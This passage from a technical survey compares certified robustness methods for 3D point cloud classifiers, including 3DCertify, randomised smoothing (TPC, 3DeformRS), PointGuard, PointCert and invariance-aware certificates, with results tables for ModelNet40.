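The boxes in effect turn the rotation into a per-point bound, because each point can move within its own box regardless of the others. This reduces the certified share from 95.7% to 54.3% for rotations of ±60° about one axis, and from 58.7% to zero for ±5° about three axes. Proving robustness to independent movements is therefore a poor way to prove robustness to rotation, even when the rotations fit inside the boxes.

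The high figures for one axis are also partly due to training, which used objects randomly rotated about the vertical axis. For three axes, the true robustness may be well above 58.7%. On a different PointNet, the rotation attack by Zhao and colleagues found a misclassified rotation within ±5.63° for only 18.0% of objects.

The Taylor bounds are nearly as good as the optimised ones and much faster to compute. For a twist, a taper and a rotation combined, they took 65 milliseconds and optimisation took 65 seconds, and both methods certified the same share of objects. For shearing, the Taylor bound is exact because the coordinates change linearly with the parameters. Even so, 3DCertify certified only 70.7% of objects for shears of up to 0.03. The failures must come from the bounds inside the network, or from objects on which the network isn't robust.

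### A better bound for max pooling

Verification loses much of its precision at max pooling. Suppose a layer takes the maximum y of two numbers, x₁ between −1 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0 and 1. DeepPoly, the verifier that 3DCertify builds on, uses the bounds x₂ ≤ y ≤ 1. The upper bound is a constant, so it doesn't reflect how y depends on x₂.

Lorenz and colleagues replace it with y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂, since the maximum is at most 0.25 when x₂ is 0 and exactly 1 when x₂ is 1. They find such limits by computing the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains both the case where x₁ is larger and the case where x₂ is. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify takes the maximum in groups of up to ten and combines the groups.

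The new bound makes more difference for larger clouds. The table gives the certified percentage for ±3° about one axis, without splitting the range.

| Points | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly's bound | 95.1 | 91.3 | 51.1 | 28.1 |
| New bound | 97.5 | 93.5 | 66.7 | 37.1 |

Both methods still certify far fewer objects at 1,024 points, the usual size in attack papers. Most of the other 3DCertify experiments use 64 points and remove PointNet's T-nets, because the verifier can't compute efficient bounds for them. They also use only 100 test objects, so a figure such as 58.7% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

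### Per-point proofs at ε = 0.01

Under the per-point l∞ bound, the inputs already form boxes, so the difficulty is all inside the network. Lorenz and colleagues compared three kinds of training. Natural training uses only clean objects, and adversarial training adds clouds from a fast one-step gradient attack. Provable training passes a box through the network for every training object and penalises the worst score in the resulting box.

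| Pooling | Training | Accuracy, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified, 64 points | Certified, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Natural | 85.7 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Max | Adversarial | 84.4 | 85.6 | 22.2 | 3.2 |
| Max | Provable | 77.6 | 79.1 | 91.4 | 84.7 |
| Average | Natural | 81.9 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | Adversarial | 80.1 | 80.7 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
| Average | Provable | 72.7 | 72.6 | 85.3 | 76.7 |

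With max pooling and provable training, the network classifies 77.6% of objects correctly at 64 points and is certified on 91.4% of those, or 70.9% of all objects. At 256 points, it is correct and certified on 67.0% of all objects. Provable training lowers accuracy by 7 to 8 percentage points with max pooling and by 9 to 11 with average pooling.

After adversarial training, average pooling has a higher certified share than max pooling. DeepPoly can represent an average exactly but only approximates a maximum, so the higher share doesn't show that average pooling is more robust. After provable training, max pooling has the higher share, because this training makes the network easy to verify as well as robust. A provably trained network with max pooling reached a certified share of 94.9% at 2,048 points, with an accuracy of 77.4%. Large clouds can therefore be certified, but the network has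 to be trained for it.

The zeros for natural training mean that 3DCertify found no proofs. An attack at ε = 0.01 may still fail to fool the network on some objects.

### Randomised smoothing

Relaxation requires analysing every layer of a network, whereas randomised smoothing requires only the network's predictions. Smoothing creates a classifier that runs the original network on many copies of the cloud, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent prediction. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

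Suppose the noise in every coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer can't change under any displacement with a global L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.128. The proof works because a small displacement shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap so much that the probability of any answer can't change far.

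A program has to estimate these probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, usually 99.9%. The number of samples also limits the radius. If the classifier gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies, the best lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.993, which limits R to about 2.46σ.

*TPC* reports such certificates for PointNet. It also derives a result for the cube with ε = 0.01 from an L2 ball that contains the cube. The table compares these results with 3DCertify's, as percentages of all objects.

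| Points | TPC, global L2 of 0.05 | TPC, global L2 of 0.1 | TPC, l∞ of 0.01 | 3DCertify, l∞ of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.1 | 61.9 | 70.9 | not reported |
| 64 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| 256 | 84.2 | 77.3 | 47.0 | 67.0 |

Clouds with more points do better under the L2 bound and worse under the l∞ bound. For a cloud of N points, an L2 ball that contains the l∞ cube needs a radius of √(3N)·ε, which is 0.07 for 16 points and 0.28 for 256. The paper prints the inequality between the two norms the wrong way round for this purpose, but its figures fit the correct version. The researchers cite a proof that other kinds of noise can't avoid the problem, because the largest l∞ radius that smoothing can usefully certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

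### Smoothing over angles instead of coordinates

The smoothed classifier can randomise a transformation's parameters instead of the points' coordinates. To certify rotation about the z axis, it turns the object by many random angles and takes a vote. If an attacker has already turned the object by 20°, the distribution of angles only shifts by 20°, so the formula for R applies unchanged, with σ and R as angles. This holds even though a 20° turn moves some points by a third of the sphere's radius.

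This works when the parameters of two transformations applied in a row add up, as they do for rotation, shearing and twisting about a fixed axis. It fails for rotations in general, because a turn of 10° about x followed by 10° about y isn't a turn of 20° about the diagonal between them. It also fails for tapering, because two tapers in a row don't make another taper.

For these cases, TPC returns to adding noise to the coordinates and covers the parameter range with many small L2 balls. Changing the taper parameter by t moves a cloud of N points in the unit sphere by at most t·√N/2, measured in L2 norm over the whole cloud. For 64 points, a certified radius of 0.1 therefore covers parameters within 0.025 of a tested value, and eight such intervals cover a range of ±0.2. Rotations about an arbitrary axis need a grid over both the axis and the angle.

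The next table compares TPC with 3DCertify on clouds of 64 points. The figures are again percentages of all objects, so the 58.7% for three axes appears as 49.6%.

| Transformation | Range | TPC | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about z | ±60° | 83.8 | 81.0 |
| Rotation about z | ±180° | 81.3 | not reported |
| Rotation about three axes in turn | ±5° | 69.2 | 49.6 |
| Rotation about any axis | 15° | 55.5 | not reported |
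| Shear | 0.03 | 83.4 | 59.8 |
| Twist | ±20° | 83.8 | 20.3 |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 76.5 | 23.9 |
| Any linear map | 0.2 | 59.9 | not reported |

The gap is largest for twisting, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proof method. TPC trained its own networks on transformed objects and then smoothed them, while the 3DCertify figures come from other networks without smoothing. The guarantees also differ, since 3DCertify's hold with certainty and TPC's with 99.9% confidence.

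TPC also handles large clouds better. For rotations of ±3° about the z axis, it certified 90.5% of objects at 1,024 points, compared with 32.3% for 3DCertify without splitting. Smoothing does not depend on the network's internal structure, so the researchers could also apply it to CurveNet, a newer and more complicated network. For twists of up to ±180°, CurveNet reached 86.2% and PointNet 64.3%.

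The last row of the table covers every matrix whose difference from the identity has a Frobenius norm of at most 0.2. This includes every rotation of up to 8.1°, and stretching or shrinking the object by up to 20% along one direction. The stretching attack by Zhao and colleagues needed distortions of roughly this size to fool PointNet when it started from small rotations. TPC's 59.9% suggests that training and smoothing can protect many objects from such changes, although the networks and cloud sizes differ.

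### How much depends on the training data

*3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) also smooths over the parameters of transformations. For rotations, it draws the angles uniformly from −λ to λ, which gives a certified range of λ·(p_A − p_B). If λ is 180° and the top two classes get 80% and 10% of the vote, the range is 126°. For rotations about several axes, the limit applies to the sum of the absolute angles. The paper reports that its certificate for a 3° rotation about z on clouds of 1,024 points is three times as large as 3DCertify's and takes a twentieth of the time.

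They certified four networks on ModelNet40, with 1,024 points per cloud. The table gives the average certified radius, with angles in radians.

| Network | Rotation about z | Rotation about three axes | Translation | Noise on every coordinate (global L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 2.64 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| PointNet++ | 1.45 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| DGCNN | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
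| CurveNet | 0.76 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.08 |

PointNet's radius of 2.64 radians (151°) is for a network trained on objects rotated about the z axis. On ScanObjectNN, where it was trained without these rotations, its average radius was 0.30 radians (17°). CurveNet, which was trained on shifted objects, has by far the largest radius for translation. The ranking of the networks therefore reflects their training data as much as their design.

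Even CurveNet's three-axis radius of 0.34 allows only about 6.5° per axis if the attacker turns the object equally about all three. The values in the last column are also small. If 1,024 points share a global norm of 0.10 equally, each moves 0.003. The attack by Liu, Yu and Su that nearly always fooled an undefended PointNet had a global budget ten times as large. For budgets between these two, neither the certificates nor the attacks show how robust a smoothed network is.

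### Counting the changed points

None of the methods so far covers an attacker who adds or deletes points. Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, limit the number of changed points instead of the distance they move. They define the size of a change from T to T* as

max(|T|, |T*|) − |T ∩ T*|,

where |T| is the number of points in T and T ∩ T* contains the points that both clouds share. Moving, adding or deleting 30 points gives a size of 30 in each case. It doesn't matter how far the moved points go.

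PointGuard draws many small random samples from the cloud, classifies each one and takes a vote. If an attacker moves 30 of 1,024 points, a random sample of 16 points misses all of them 62% of the time. At most 38% of the votes can change, so the winner stays the same if it led by more than 76 percentage points. With samples of 64 points, 86% contain a moved point, and no lead is large enough. Smaller samples make the vote more robust, but they give the network fewer points from which to recognise the object.

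On ModelNet40, PointGuard with samples of 16 points had a certified accuracy of 69.7% when an attacker could move 30 points anywhere. An attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended PointNet to 0%, and randomised smoothing had a certified accuracy of 0%. Liu, Jia and Gong prove that their certified size can't be improved without assumptions about the network. The sparse attack by Tang and colleagues moved 34 points on average to fool PointNet, so a certificate for 30 points is relevant to real attacks.

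PointGuard's certificate doesn't cover even a tiny displacement of the whole cloud. If every point moves by 0.001, the two clouds have no points in common and the size of the change is N, the number of points in the cloud. PointGuard and the per-point certificates therefore protect against nearly opposite kinds of attack.

PointGuard estimates its votes from random samples, so its guarantee is probabilistic. *PointCert* (2023) provides a deterministic guarantee for the same kinds of attack. A fixed rule for dividing the cloud can make this possible. Suppose a rule assigns each point to one of 400 groups using only its coordinates, and the network classifies each group separately, giving one vote per group. Moving a point changes at most two groups, the one it leaves and the one it enters. Moving 30 points therefore changes at most 60 votes, which can reduce a lead by at most 120, so any larger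 lead is guaranteed to survive.

Voting can also certify a global L2 radius. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) presents *FreqCert*, which uses a graph Fourier transform to separate broad features of the shape from fine detail. The method selects points from overlapping frequency bands, classifies each selection and takes a majority vote. The paper derives a formula for the certified radius and reports gains on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, especially under strong attacks.

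### Extending a certificate to every symmetric copy

A certificate can cover more than its stated bound if some transformations never change the network's output. Suppose a network is certified to give the same answer for every cloud within ε of x, and rotation never changes its answer. The certificate then also covers every rotated copy of those clouds, however large the rotation. Schuchardt and colleagues prove the general version, in which the correct output may itself rotate with the input.

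3DCertify's per-point certificates for PointNet also cover every reordering of the points, because PointNet's output doesn't depend on their order. They would extend to rotations in the same way only if the network were exactly rotation-invariant, which an ordinary PointNet is not, even after training on many rotated objects.

Schuchardt and colleagues know of no certification method built for rotation-invariant networks, so they use smoothing, with noise that must preserve the invariance. Gaussian noise with the same σ in every direction has the same distribution after any rotation, so smoothing an invariant network with it gives another invariant classifier. Noise drawn uniformly from a cube lacks this property. With Gaussian noise, the certificate holds for the aligned distance under rotation, shift and reordering.

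The point cloud experiment considered only one symmetry, the order of the points. PointNet and DGCNN, smoothed with σ = 0.2 on ModelNet40, both kept an accuracy above 80%. DGCNN's certified accuracy was clearly higher than PointNet's as the L2 distance increased. This noise typically moves a point by about a third of the sphere's radius, and for 1,024 points its global norm would be about 11. By the formula for R, 1,000 samples could certify a radius of at most 0.49. A smoothed classifier therefore has to classify correctly under random noise far larger than the adversarial perturbations its certificate covers.

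They also certified networks that predict the forces on the atoms of a molecule. For changes of up to 2 femtometres in the atoms' positions, measured by the global L2 norm, the average bound on the change in the predicted forces was between a thirteenth and a half of the average test error. Two femtometres is about a fifty-thousandth of the length of a typical chemical bond, so these certificates concern small numerical and measurement errors more than attacks.

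According to Schuchardt and colleagues, *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) had already extended certificates for point clouds to all symmetric copies. It also used the invariance to strengthen the smoothing guarantee itself. The standard formula for R has to hold for the worst possible network with the observed votes. If that network isn't invariant, a proof that considers only invariant networks can rule it out and may certify a larger region.

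Invariance can extend a certificate, but this helps only if the certificate is good. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compared ten network designs on five kinds of data. The rotation-invariant designs resisted changes of pose best but were among the least robust to noise on four of the five. These results are measurements with random noise rather than proofs, but they suggest that a network certified for every rotation may withstand only small movements of individual points.

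### Certificates for the Hausdorff distance

All these certificates limit how far points move, how many points change or the parameters of a transformation. None is stated as a limit on the Hausdorff distance, but some imply a Hausdorff bound for clouds of N points. When the original points are more than 2r apart, a symmetric Hausdorff bound of r amounts to a per-point bound of r, as shown earlier, so the global L2 norm of the perturbation is at most √N·r.

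TPC's certificate for a global L2 norm of 0.1 covers 70.8% of objects at 64 points. It extends to a Hausdorff distance of 0.0125 for those objects whose points are all more than 0.025 apart, a condition that about 73% of random 64-point clouds on the unit sphere would meet. At 1,024 points, the same L2 bound would extend only to a Hausdorff distance of 0.003, and fewer than 1% of random clouds would be spaced widely enough.

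PointNet's max pooling makes it possible to avoid the spacing condition. As explained earlier, a proof that uses only the range of each feature from the pooling step onwards also covers every cloud within the same symmetric Hausdorff distance, whatever its number of points. Provable training in 3DCertify already propagates boxes through the network and narrows their final ranges. Checking the trained networks with these boxes alone, instead of the more precise DeepPoly bounds, might therefore certify a Hausdorff distance of 0.01 even at 2,048 points. Lorenz and colleagues obtained their 94.9% at that size with DeepPoly, so it doesn't show how many objects would pass with boxes alone.
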